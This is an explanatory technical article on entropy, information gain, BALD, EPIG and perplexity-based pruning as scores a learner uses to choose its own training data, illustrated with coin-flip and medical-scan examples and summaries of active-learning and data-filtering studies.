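# Information gain and entropy as criteria for an AI agent choosing its own training data

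## The data-selection loop and the quantities used to score data

Most machine-learning systems train on a dataset that people assembled beforehand. Some systems instead choose, while they learn, which data to obtain or train on next. Such a learner gives each candidate piece of data a number, called an acquisition score, and takes the candidate with the highest score. Many of these scores come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and information gain measures how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs.

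Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to measure the value of an experiment to someone who wants knowledge about the world and has no particular decision to make. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which data to collect optimal experimental design, and machine learning researchers usually call it active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, writes that a learner that picks its own data can reach higher accuracy with fewer labelled examples. This matters most where data are slow or expensive to collect. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, write that in some industrial settings a single training point takes days to gather and costs thousands of dollars.

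### The loop

Cohn and colleagues describe active learning as a closed loop. With the acquisition score written in, it runs like this:

1. The learner has a model, fitted to whatever data it already holds.
2. It computes the acquisition score of every candidate within reach.
3. It obtains the candidate with the highest score, by paying for a label, running an experiment or taking an action.
4. It adds the result to its training set and updates the model.
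5. It scores the candidates again, because the old scores came from a model that is now out of date.

In the data-selection loop, the model influences which data it is trained on, so the training set is no longer a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. Cohn and colleagues had to reweight the examples for one of their models against a separate reference sample, since otherwise it would have learned the distribution of its own queries. They also warn against tuning a model by cross-validation (holding back part of the training set as a test), because a training set that the learner chose may not represent the inputs that matter.

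Finding the best whole set of data points is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for large problems (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*). The loop therefore usually adds one point at a time, choosing the best next point and then reassessing. The paper cites theoretical results showing that this greedy policy can come close to the optimum.

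### Asking, filtering and acting

The same loop appears in settings that differ in what the learner can see before it commits.

A learner that asks for labels has a set of unlabeled inputs, such as photographs without captions or sentences that haven't been classified. It scores the inputs and picks one, and a person or an instrument supplies the label. Because the learner doesn't know the label when it scores an input, it has to average over the labels it might get.

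A learner that filters an existing dataset can see each example's label before deciding whether to keep it. Houlsby and colleagues point this out about the Informative Vector Machine, an earlier algorithm for thinning out a dataset before training. Similarly, a program can measure how badly a language model predicts each word of a document before deciding whether to train the model on it. Filtering therefore requires no new labels, but it cannot find anything that the dataset lacks.

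An agent that acts in a world affects what it observes through its actions. Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues built such an agent in *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (2019) for small control problems, including a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. In each round, the agent searches for the action sequence expected to be most informative under its current model, executes it, records the resulting states and updates the model. It plans whole sequences because informative states may be several steps away, and planning only one step ahead would ignore the long-term effects of its actions. Each choice also affects later choices, since where the agent ends up determines what it can observe next.

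Only a learner that filters existing data can compute a score that depends on the actual outcome, such as the model's loss on an example, before selecting the data. A learner that asks for labels or acts to collect data must use an expected score computed from its own model, so the reliability of the score depends on how good that model is.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross entropy

An example with four coins shows how the quantities differ. A learner can flip any of the coins, and each flip is a candidate piece of data.

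- Coin A always lands heads.
- Coin B is fair.
- Coin C is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal chances.
- Coin D lands heads either with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1, again with equal chances.

The learner has only this information, so before the first flip it assigns heads a probability of 1 for coin A and 1/2 for each of the other coins.

*Surprisal*, also called negative log likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability q(x) that the model gave to the outcome x it then observed:

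surprisal(x) = −log q(x)

The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability one eighth has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The average surprisal over a dataset is the usual training loss of classifiers and language models. The first flip of B, C or D has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit for the learner, whichever side comes up.

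*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a distribution p measured against itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the learner's forecast of the next observation is called the predictive entropy, and it is 0 bits for coin A and 1 bit for each of B, C and D. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives a useful interpretation of predictive entropy, drawn from earlier work in decision theory, as the loss the learner expects from its best forecast. Suppose the learner must announce a forecast, and its loss is the surprisal of the actual outcome. The learner expects the smallest loss if it announces what it actually believes, and that expected loss is the entropy of its belief. (If it had to predict a single number and its loss were the squared error, the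 smallest expected loss would be the variance.) Predictive entropy therefore depends only on the learner's beliefs, so it is low even for a learner that is confidently wrong.

*Cross entropy* brings in the outside world. It is the expected surprisal of a model q on data that come from a source p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that the learner pays for using q when the truth is p:

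D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Splitting the logarithm in this last formula into two terms gives the identity that connects all three:

cross entropy = entropy + KL divergence, or H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the source. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which also depends on the order of its arguments. If a model assigns heads a probability of one half and the coin has two heads, the divergence is 1 bit per flip. But if the model assigns heads a probability of 1 and the coin is fair, the divergence is infinite, because tails can occur and the model gives it a probability of zero.

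The coins show why the split matters for choosing data. Suppose coin C is two-headed and coin D is the one that lands heads nine times in ten. If the learner forecasts one half, its cross entropy is 1 bit on B, C and D. For B, that bit is all entropy, which no amount of study will lower. For C, it is all KL divergence, which one flip removes. For D, it is 0.47 bits of entropy and 0.53 bits of KL divergence. A learner that looks only at its loss cannot tell these cases apart. It also cannot compute the split directly, because that requires p, which it is trying to learn.

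### Information gain

What the learner can do is compare its own hypotheses. Write θ for the hypothesis (for coin C, "two-headed" or "two-tailed") and p(θ) for the learner's current belief about it. After an observation y, Bayes' rule turns p(θ) into p(θ | y). The *information gain* of that observation is the distance the belief has moved:

information gain = D( p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ) )

A second convention, used for example in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), defines the gain from a single experiment as the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. The two conventions agree on average but can differ sharply on one observation. Suppose coin D lands heads once, so that the learner now puts 90% on the heads-heavy version, and then lands tails. The belief returns to fifty-fifty. Entropy has gone up by 0.53 bits, so the gain is negative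 by the second convention, even though the learner has learned that its confidence was premature. The KL divergence is a positive 0.74 bits.

Before the observation, only the expected value is available, and here the conventions coincide:

expected information gain = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y) ]

The expectation runs over the outcomes the learner thinks possible. This is the mutual information between hypothesis and observation. In this form it is awkward to compute. Houlsby and colleagues observe that it takes a separate update of the model for every candidate and every possible answer, and that for a model with many parameters even the entropy of θ is usually out of reach. Their way round the difficulty is that mutual information is symmetric. What y tells about θ equals what θ tells about y, so one can exchange the two:

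expected information gain = H(y) − E[ H(y | θ) ]

This score is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy once the hypothesis is known. Both terms now concern the next observation, which may be as simple as heads or tails. The score is high when the learner's overall prediction is uncertain but the individual hypotheses give confident predictions that disagree. For the coins, the second term can be calculated directly. Several methods estimate it for large neural networks, where the hypotheses cannot be listed.

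| Coin | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy given the hypothesis (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Predictive entropy separates only A from the rest, because B, C and D all score 1 bit. Expected information gain ranks C first, D second, and A and B tied for last. There is nothing left to learn about A or B, even though A is perfectly predictable and B is perfectly unpredictable.

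The difference grows after another step of the loop. After one flip of C, the learner knows everything about it, and both scores drop to zero. After one flip of D, predictive entropy is 0.68 bits and expected information gain is 0.21 bits. B's predictive entropy stays at 1 bit and its expected information gain at zero, however many times it is flipped. An entropy-seeking learner therefore ends up flipping B, the fair coin, forever, which is a small version of what curiosity researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

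Schultheis and colleagues state that sampling wherever the model is most uncertain fails when the underlying system is random, because the score does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. This problem does not arise when the noise is the same for every candidate, because the second term of the formula is then constant and ranking by entropy gives the same order as ranking by information gain. Houlsby and colleagues note that maximum entropy sampling, an older method, was designed for this case and that it goes wrong in classification, where some inputs are much noisier than others.

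### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Predictive entropy is the sum of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the source and remains however much data the learner collects, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and which more data would remove. The standard method measures the aleatoric part by the expected entropy given the hypothesis and the epistemic part by the mutual information. By this method, the uncertainty is all aleatoric for coin B, all epistemic for coin C, and 47% aleatoric and 53% epistemic for coin D. The method is still in everyday use. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) applies it to a finite collection of predicted distributions by replacing each expectation with a plain average.

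In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but dispute the interpretation of mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. A fifth coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, has the same predictive entropy as coin C, 1 bit. The learner knows a good deal about C, since only two possibilities remain, and next to nothing about the fifth coin. Yet the mutual information is 1 bit for C and only about 0.28 bits for the fifth coin. Wimmer and colleagues think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner is completely ignorant, and mutual information is not.

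This is a good objection to using mutual information to measure ignorance. It is a much weaker objection to using it as an acquisition score, and Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that Houlsby and colleagues had that somewhat different purpose in mind. One flip of C resolves the uncertainty about it, while one flip of the unknown coin reveals little. The unknown coin's low score correctly reflects the value of the next flip, but leaves out the value of the hundred flips after that, which a greedy learner does not consider.

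A more troublesome problem for a learner that acts on the score is that it computes every term from its own model. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that expected information gain is only an estimate of what the learner would find out, made by simulating future data from its current beliefs, and that the estimate can be far off when there are few observations. They show this even in toy models where exact calculation is possible and the learner is certain to find the truth eventually. David MacKay acknowledged a related problem in the abstract of his 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, where he wrote that all his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space and that this may be their main weakness.

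Suppose coin D's true chance of heads is 0.6, which is neither of the values the learner allows for. With enough flips, the learner will become practically certain that the value is 0.9, the closer of its two options. Expected information gain will then be near zero, so the learner will choose other data, even though its loss on the coin is about 1.42 bits per flip. A forecaster that knew the true chance would have a loss of 0.97 bits per flip, and a learner that had never flipped the coin would have a loss of 1.

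Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which the definition and the measure contradict each other. To see this with the coins, suppose coin C is locked in a box and the learner can flip only coin B, as often as it likes. The learner's uncertainty about C is 1 bit, all of it epistemic by the mutual-information measure. Flipping B never reduces it, though a single flip of C would remove it. (Young's noisy version of the construction has the numbers of coin D, 0.37 nats or 0.53 bits.) If the box opens occasionally, the learner can make progress, but the number of flips it needs is inversely proportional to how often the box opens.

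Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the data a learner can obtain, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* takes a similar view, defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. Young argues that the distinction matters even if "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other, because working systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. For an agent that chooses its own data, the sources it can access determine which of its uncertainties count as reducible.

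An agent must also choose what it wants information about, and MacKay's three criteria differ in this choice. Flipping coin C yields a full bit, more than coin D, but that bit is useless to a learner whose only task is to forecast D. Young shows that an observation can even increase a learner's epistemic uncertainty about its target. Suppose there are two independent fair bits, one hidden and one that the learner has to predict, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Knowing the hidden bit would not help with the prediction before the reading, but would determine it completely afterward. The epistemic part of the uncertainty therefore rises from zero to 1 bit, though the learner can predict no better than before.

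A statistician who computes one of these scores by hand can reject the top-scoring experiment if it looks silly, but an agent running the loop unattended picks the highest-scoring option every time, over thousands of rounds. If the agent acts in the world, it may also be able to change what there is to observe. What does an agent do when it maximizes each of these scores?

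## Choosing what to label: entropy and expected information gain

A learner that only requests labels is the simplest case, because its choices affect only its own training set. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 unlabeled scans and can pay a radiologist to read 300 of them. The learner predicts the probability of a tumor in each scan and must use those predictions to choose which 300 to send.

### Labeling the most uncertain item

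*Uncertainty sampling* usually means labeling the item with the highest predictive entropy. Jung, Salehi and Schmeink (2026), in *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions*, call it the most frequently used approach and describe two simpler versions. The "least confident" score picks the item whose most probable label has the lowest probability, and margin sampling picks the item with the smallest gap between its top two labels. With two classes, all three methods favor items closest to 50/50 and rank them identically, but with three classes their rankings can differ. For example, margin sampling picks an item with predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 over one with predictions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 because the first has a margin of zero, while the other two methods pick the second.

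High-entropy items lie near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to the other. If the prediction is uncertain because the model has seen too few examples there, a label helps. But some scans are so blurred that radiologists would split evenly on the diagnosis, and the learner keeps sending those to be labeled, just as it kept flipping the fair coin.

Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the decision boundary, and maximum entropy sampling did poorly. It was equivalent to their own score on a dataset without noise, and it did about as well on many of the real datasets they tried, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. So the damage depends on how many ambiguous items the pool holds, which the learner usually doesn't know in advance.

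Uncertainty sampling can also fail when no item is ambiguous. Jung and colleagues trained a small network on a toy grid of points, with 20 rounds of ten labels each. Selecting by the least-confident score kept refining the boundaries in the bottom-left part of the grid and never found the other two, so the network reached 77% accuracy. Random choice gave 86%, and K-Centers, which ignores uncertainty and picks the items farthest from anything already labeled, gave 94%. A network can be very confident about a region where it has seen no examples. Its entropy there is then low, so uncertainty sampling doesn't select items from that region.

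Houlsby and colleagues also tried the opposite policy, choosing items to minimize the learner's expected error on its own data, and found that it usually failed badly because it picked only "safe" points.

### From Lindley to BALD

Lindley had valued an experiment by how much we expect to learn from it, whatever anyone later does with the knowledge. MacKay (1992) points out that the best design then doesn't depend on the tests people will apply to the data or on the losses attached to any decision. Houlsby and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, since whoever collects the data may not yet know the loss function or the test distribution, or may want a model that does well on several.

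*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes two of MacKay's three criteria. Total information gain is the expected information gain about all of the model's parameters. Mean marginal information gain is the average gain about the model's predictions on a fixed list of inputs. Researchers took up the first criterion but rarely used the second.

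In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues made the first criterion easy to compute by exchanging the roles of hypothesis and observation. The resulting score, which they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy once the hypothesis is known. With 100,000 scans and two possible labels, the exchange saves the learner about 200,000 updates for every scan it chooses.

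They worked it out for the Gaussian process classifier, a model that has infinitely many parameters, so that the entropy of θ isn't even well defined. For each input x, the model holds a belief about a hidden number f, and the belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A fixed function Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns f into a probability. With h(p) for the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p, the score comes out, to a close approximation, as

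BALD(x) = h( Φ( μ / √(σ² + 1) ) ) − C · exp( −μ² / (2(σ² + C²)) ) / √(σ² + C²)

where C is about 1.04. On the decision boundary μ is zero, so the first term is 1 bit at every point along it, and uncertainty sampling cannot choose between these points. The second term does separate them. If the learner knows f exactly (σ² = 0), the score is zero: the item is a coin flip, and the learner knows that it is. At σ² = 1 the score is about 0.28 bits, and at σ² = 10 about 0.69.

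BALD can also choose which pair of items to ask a person about next when learning their preferences. Houlsby and colleagues treat the answer to "do you prefer u or v?" as a yes/no label on the pair. The hidden number is then the difference between the values the person places on the two items.

### Computing BALD from an ensemble or from dropout

An ordinary neural network has one set of weights and no belief spread over hypotheses. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) name this problem as one of two obstacles to active learning with deep networks (the other is that they need a lot of data). They got around this problem with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Engineers normally use dropout only in training. If it stays on afterward, each pass of the same image through the network gives a slightly different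 prediction, and the learner treats each pass as a separate hypothesis.

An ensemble of separately trained models does the same job. Bickford Smith and colleagues computed BALD both ways, counting each tree of a random forest as one hypothesis, and for a neural network each of 100 dropout passes. The procedure is short:

1. Collect the predicted probabilities for the item from every hypothesis.
2. Average the predictions and take the entropy of the average.
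3. Take the entropy of each prediction separately and average those entropies.
4. Subtract the second number from the first.

With two models and a yes/no label, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Model 1's probability of "yes" | Model 2's probability of "yes" | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
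| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the first two rows the same score. BALD gives the first row zero because both models predict even odds for that item. It ranks the second row highest because a label would be strong evidence against one of the models.

An older method, query by committee, also looks for disagreement, but it counts each model's prediction as one vote. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives 0.49, the vote is split as evenly as it is for 0.9 and 0.1. BALD scores the 0.51 and 0.49 case at about 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues found that the voting method did badly on their noisy dataset because it ignores how confident each model is.

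### Choosing a batch

So far the learner has selected one item at a time and updated after each label. Jung and colleagues write that this is highly impractical for deep networks, because each update means training the network again, and one more example would hardly change it anyway. The learner therefore selects a batch of items to be labeled together. Taking the ten or hundred items with the highest scores can fill the batch with near-copies, because similar scans get similar scores and the learner computes all the scores before any label arrives. A radiologist could then spend time labeling ten nearly identical scans.

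Take four equally likely models, each certain of its answers, and three scans. Scan 2 is a near-copy of scan 1.

| Scan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tumor | tumor | clear | clear | 1 |
| 2 | tumor | tumor | clear | clear | 1 |
| 3 | tumor | clear | clear | clear | 0.81 |

Scans 1 and 2 score highest, and their scores add up to 2 bits. But the second label only repeats the first, so together they yield 1 bit. Scans 1 and 3 together yield 1.5 bits, because their labels can single out model 1 or model 2 and otherwise leave only models 3 and 4.

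BatchBALD, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proposed in 2019, scores the batch as a whole. Jain, Liu and Gifford (2020), in *Information Condensing Active Learning*, give the formula:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_B) = H(y₁, …, y_B) − E[ H(y₁, …, y_B | θ) ]

BatchBALD replaces the entropy of a single label in the BALD formula with the joint entropy of all the labels in the batch. A label that repeats another adds nothing to the joint entropy, so scans 1 and 2 together score 1 bit, and the learner chooses scans 1 and 3 instead.

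Scoring a batch as a whole takes a lot of computation. A batch of ten items with ten possible classes has ten billion combinations of labels, and the number of possible batches also grows exponentially with batch size. Jung and colleagues describe PowerBALD, which needs less computation. It draws the batch at random from the pool, using the individual BALD scores as weights. The batch can still include near-copies, but they no longer fill it automatically.

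### Information about parameters and information about predictions

BatchBALD fixes the redundancy but still seeks information about the model's parameters. A hospital instead wants correct predictions on the scans that nobody has read. Jain and colleagues built a small example in which these two aims conflict.

There are ten equally likely models and a pool of L items, and each model is certain of every label. On item 1, models 1, 2 and 3 give labels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the other seven give label 4. On every other item, models 1 to 9 give label 1 and model 10 gives label 2. Entropies are in nats.

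BALD gives item 1 a score of 0.94 and each of the others 0.325, so the learner asks about item 1. With probability 0.3, the answer identifies the true model and no uncertainty remains. With probability 0.7, the answer is label 4, which leaves seven models, including model 10, and an uncertainty of 0.41 about each other item. Asking about item 1 therefore lowers the expected uncertainty about each other item from 0.325 to 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.287. Asking about any one of the other items instead would have shown whether model 10 is the true one, which would have reduced the uncertainty about the rest of them to 0.

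Jain and colleagues calculate that the error rate on a large pool approaches 0.17 after the first choice and 0 after the second. The 0.17 assumes a learner that guesses labels at random in proportion to its beliefs. A learner that always predicts the more probable label errs 10% of the time after the first choice, the same rate as before it requested any labels. The label with the highest BALD score does not help that learner, because none of the possible answers would change its predictions on the other items.

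Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example. Their learner has to predict a smooth function between 0 and 1, but it measures the function at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². Each measurement gives it information about the function nearby. As M grows, the total information it gains about the function goes to infinity, while the information it gains about the function's values between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

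Their remedy is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. One first says which inputs the model will have to deal with, as a target distribution from which the learner can draw an input x\* with unknown label y\*. The score of a candidate x is the expected fall in the entropy of y\* once the learner has seen the candidate's label y, averaged over the targets:

EPIG(x) = E over x\* of [ H(y\*) − E[ H(y\* | y) ] ]

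In the ten-model example, with the other items as targets, item 1 scores 0.038 (0.325 − 0.287) and each of the others scores the full 0.325, so the ranking reverses. The idea is close to MacKay's neglected mean marginal information gain, but it uses a distribution of inputs instead of his fixed list.

EPIG uses the same ensemble or dropout passes as BALD. If two models give a candidate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, BALD scores it at 0.53 bits. If they also give 0.9 and 0.1 for a target input, the candidate's label provides 0.32 bits of information about that target. If both give 0.9 for the target, the label provides no information about it, because the prediction is the same whichever model is right. The learner has to repeat this calculation for every target it draws, so for classification EPIG can take more computation than BALD.

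It also needs someone to supply the targets. Often these are more samples from the unlabeled pool. Sometimes people have samples of the real inputs but cannot have them labeled, for example because the records are private. The learner can then use those samples as targets and send other items for labeling. When the pool has the wrong mix of classes and people know the right mix, Bickford Smith and colleagues reweight the pool using the model's predictions of each item's class.

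Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that discarding irrelevant inputs first and then running BALD on the rest requires knowing what is relevant before training begins. An input that looks unusual can also share features with the inputs that matter, which makes its label worth having.

### Do these scores beat random choice?

Random choice is the main baseline for judging entropy and expected information gain, because it takes almost no computation and gives a representative training set when the pool resembles the task.

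Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with random choice and seven other methods, using Gaussian process models on three artificial datasets, standard classification datasets and three preference tasks. They counted how many labels each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance obtained by labelling the entire pool. BALD significantly outperformed random choice and needed the fewest labels on average. The next-best method needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD, but it used far more computation and had access to the test inputs. The pools were small and clean, and Gaussian processes estimate their own uncertainty much better than neural networks do.

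BALD has done worse with larger and messier pools. Bickford Smith and colleagues set up a two-class problem with points on a plane, gave the learner 50 labels and repeated the run 100 times with each score. They varied the pool from 100 to 100,000 points, always drawn from the same distribution as the test points. BALD did worse as the pool grew, and with 100,000 points it did far worse than random choice. A larger sample contains more points from the far edges of the distribution, where the model's uncertainty from lack of data is highest, and BALD chose those points. EPIG performed well with the same pool.

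Their test on images of handwritten digits also varied the pool, using a convolutional network with dropout and 300 labels. In the first version, all ten digits were equally common. In the second, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as 0 to 4, though all ten counted equally in the test. In the third, the task was only to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool held all ten digits, and the labeler answered "neither" for the other eight. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions, and its lead over BALD was largest in the third, where most of the pool was irrelevant to the task. EPIG still performed well when the learner had to rely on the pool itself to estimate what the targets would be like. On three other datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and recorded vowels), with random forests and with neural networks, EPIG sometimes clearly beat BALD and sometimes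 only matched it.

The best-known negative result came two years earlier. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna, Fei-Fei and Manning studied how outliers in the pool affect active learning for visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that BALD did no better than random choice in that study until the pool had been substantially curated. People turn to active learning because they have a huge unsorted pool and little money for labels, but in that study they would have had to sort the pool first for BALD to help.

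Jung and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single score suits every dataset and model, and they recommend combining them. Running K-Centers first, to cover the pool, and then BALD reached the same performance goals with up to 12% fewer labels and almost halved the computation needed for scoring. Even in the best case, 12% is a modest saving, far from reducing the data a learner needs to a small fraction.

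The evidence supports using BALD on small, clean pools with a model that represents its own uncertainty well. On large, mixed pools, BALD can do worse than random selection. EPIG is probably the better choice there, although most of the evidence for it comes from the people who proposed it and from fairly small problems.

### When the model is wrong

Wimmer and colleagues' objection to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty applies even when the model is right. For a learner that selects by BALD, the more practical worry is that the score measures disagreement among the hypotheses the learner holds, which may all be wrong. MacKay raised this worry in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*.

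Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a scan a 0.95 probability of being clear, but the scan shows a tumor. BALD is zero and the predictive entropy is only 0.29 bits, so a learner using either score won't send the scan to the radiologist and will never get the label that would correct the error. EPIG has the same problem because it uses the same ensemble's predictions and is zero when the models agree on a candidate. Random selection would pick such a scan occasionally.

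Part of the error comes from approximating the learner's beliefs. On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the query their method picked with the best query according to a long, computationally demanding simulation. Using the same formula, data and model, the chosen query lost about 7.5% of the available information with expectation propagation, a standard approximation, and about 42% with the cruder Laplace approximation. The approximations are rougher still for deep networks. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often computationally demanding, sensitive to modeling choices and poorly calibrated when the inputs have many dimensions.

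A learner can also lower its measured uncertainty without learning much. In a test by Houlsby and colleagues, the Informative Vector Machine, which sees the labels before it selects points, picked points of only one class from the noisy block. This selection made the noisy region look orderly, so the entropy of the learner's beliefs fell rapidly, a drop that Houlsby and colleagues call artificial.

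In the example of the scan that shows a tumor, the ranking itself is wrong, so it doesn't help to reply to Wimmer and colleagues that a poor measure of ignorance can still be a good acquisition score. One remedy is to widen the set of hypotheses. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that BALD occasionally did badly on its first few labels, and suspected that the model was overfitting because they had fixed its settings (such as the assumed smoothness of the function) in advance. A learner can also use a probability distribution over those settings, though this takes considerable computation. For everyday use, Houlsby and colleagues suggest the simpler fix of picking the first few points at random and then tuning the settings.

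Yao and colleagues drop the distribution over hypotheses. The user states a goal, such as low loss on a set of target inputs, and the learner estimates how the goal would change if training gave a candidate slightly more weight. The estimate multiplies three things: how the goal responds to each parameter, how loosely the existing data constrain that parameter, and how strongly the candidate would push on it. On image and text classification, they report matching the performance of uncertainty-based methods with substantially fewer labels. But the push depends on the candidate's label, which the learner doesn't have yet, so they go back to using an ensemble to guess it. A confident mistake shared by the whole ensemble can still distort the estimate.

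Methods that aim for coverage depend less on the model's confidence, which is one reason to run K-Centers before BALD. But they still depend on what the model has learned. K-Centers measures distance between features from the network's last hidden layer. If the network has not learned to tell a tumor from a shadow, a scan showing one and a scan showing the other will have similar features, and the learner may label only one of them.

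## Choosing training text by its loss

Unlike the learner in the hospital, a language model choosing among documents already has the labels, because each document contains the words the model has to predict. It can therefore score a text by its actual negative log likelihood.

Developers use this loss mainly to filter data for pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Much of that text is spam or machine-generated filler.

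### Perplexity and two opposite rules

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *perplexity* of a text with n tokens is the exponential of the model's average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log q(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) )

If the loss is in bits, perplexity is 2, rather than e, raised to the power of the average loss. A model with an average loss of 4 bits per token has a perplexity of 16, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at every step. Ranking texts by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by average loss.

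People have used this ranking in opposite ways. Some keep the low-loss text because it is clean. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier projects that discarded high-perplexity web pages as unnatural language, using Wikipedia as the standard. Others keep the high-loss text because a model has little left to learn from text it already predicts well. *PPL-Factory* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, treats low-loss examples as easy and high-loss ones as a source of surprising signals.

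Suppose a model can train on a string of random characters, with a loss of 9 bits per token, a cookie notice that appears on thousands of websites, with a loss of 0.5, or a passage from a physics textbook, with a loss of 4. A rule that picks the text with the highest loss chooses the random string, which no model can learn to predict, while a rule that picks the lowest chooses the cookie notice, which the model already predicts well. Loss is the sum of the source's entropy and the model's own error, and neither rule separates the two.

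A third rule keeps text from the middle of the ranking, which here would be the physics passage. But even the best model has a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit on a table of random decimal digits, so the table ranks in the middle too.

### What perplexity pruning achieved

Marion and colleagues compared the three rules on a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after basic cleaning. They scored every stretch of text with a separate *reference model*, then trained models from scratch on the lowest-, middle- or highest-scoring part, keeping between 10% and 70% of the data.

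Training a small model on the middle half of the data, ranked by loss under a 52-billion-parameter reference model, lowered its perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything. The middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. The lowest-loss text was consistently the worst choice. Two other scores that needed more compute, one of which measured how much of a text the reference model had memorized, did about as well as random pruning. In the larger runs, with 1.5 billion parameters, random pruning sometimes beat using all the data, so a small gain over the unpruned baseline is weak evidence for any score. However, perplexity pruning beat random pruning at every dataset size.

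Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, tried a much smaller reference model, with 125 million parameters, on two pools of text. The Pile combines 22 sources and is about 16% general web pages, while Dolma is about 81%. They kept half of each pool, trained models with one billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores zero.

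| Text kept | Accuracy, the Pile | Accuracy, Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the highest-perplexity half of the data worked best on the Pile, while keeping the middle worked best on Dolma. Keeping the middle of the Pile was slightly worse than not pruning at all. The best settings also improved three-billion-parameter models, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts which part of the ranking to keep, so a developer has to find out by training models. Both datasets had already gone through basic cleaning, which probably explains why keeping high-perplexity text didn't fill the training set with garbage.

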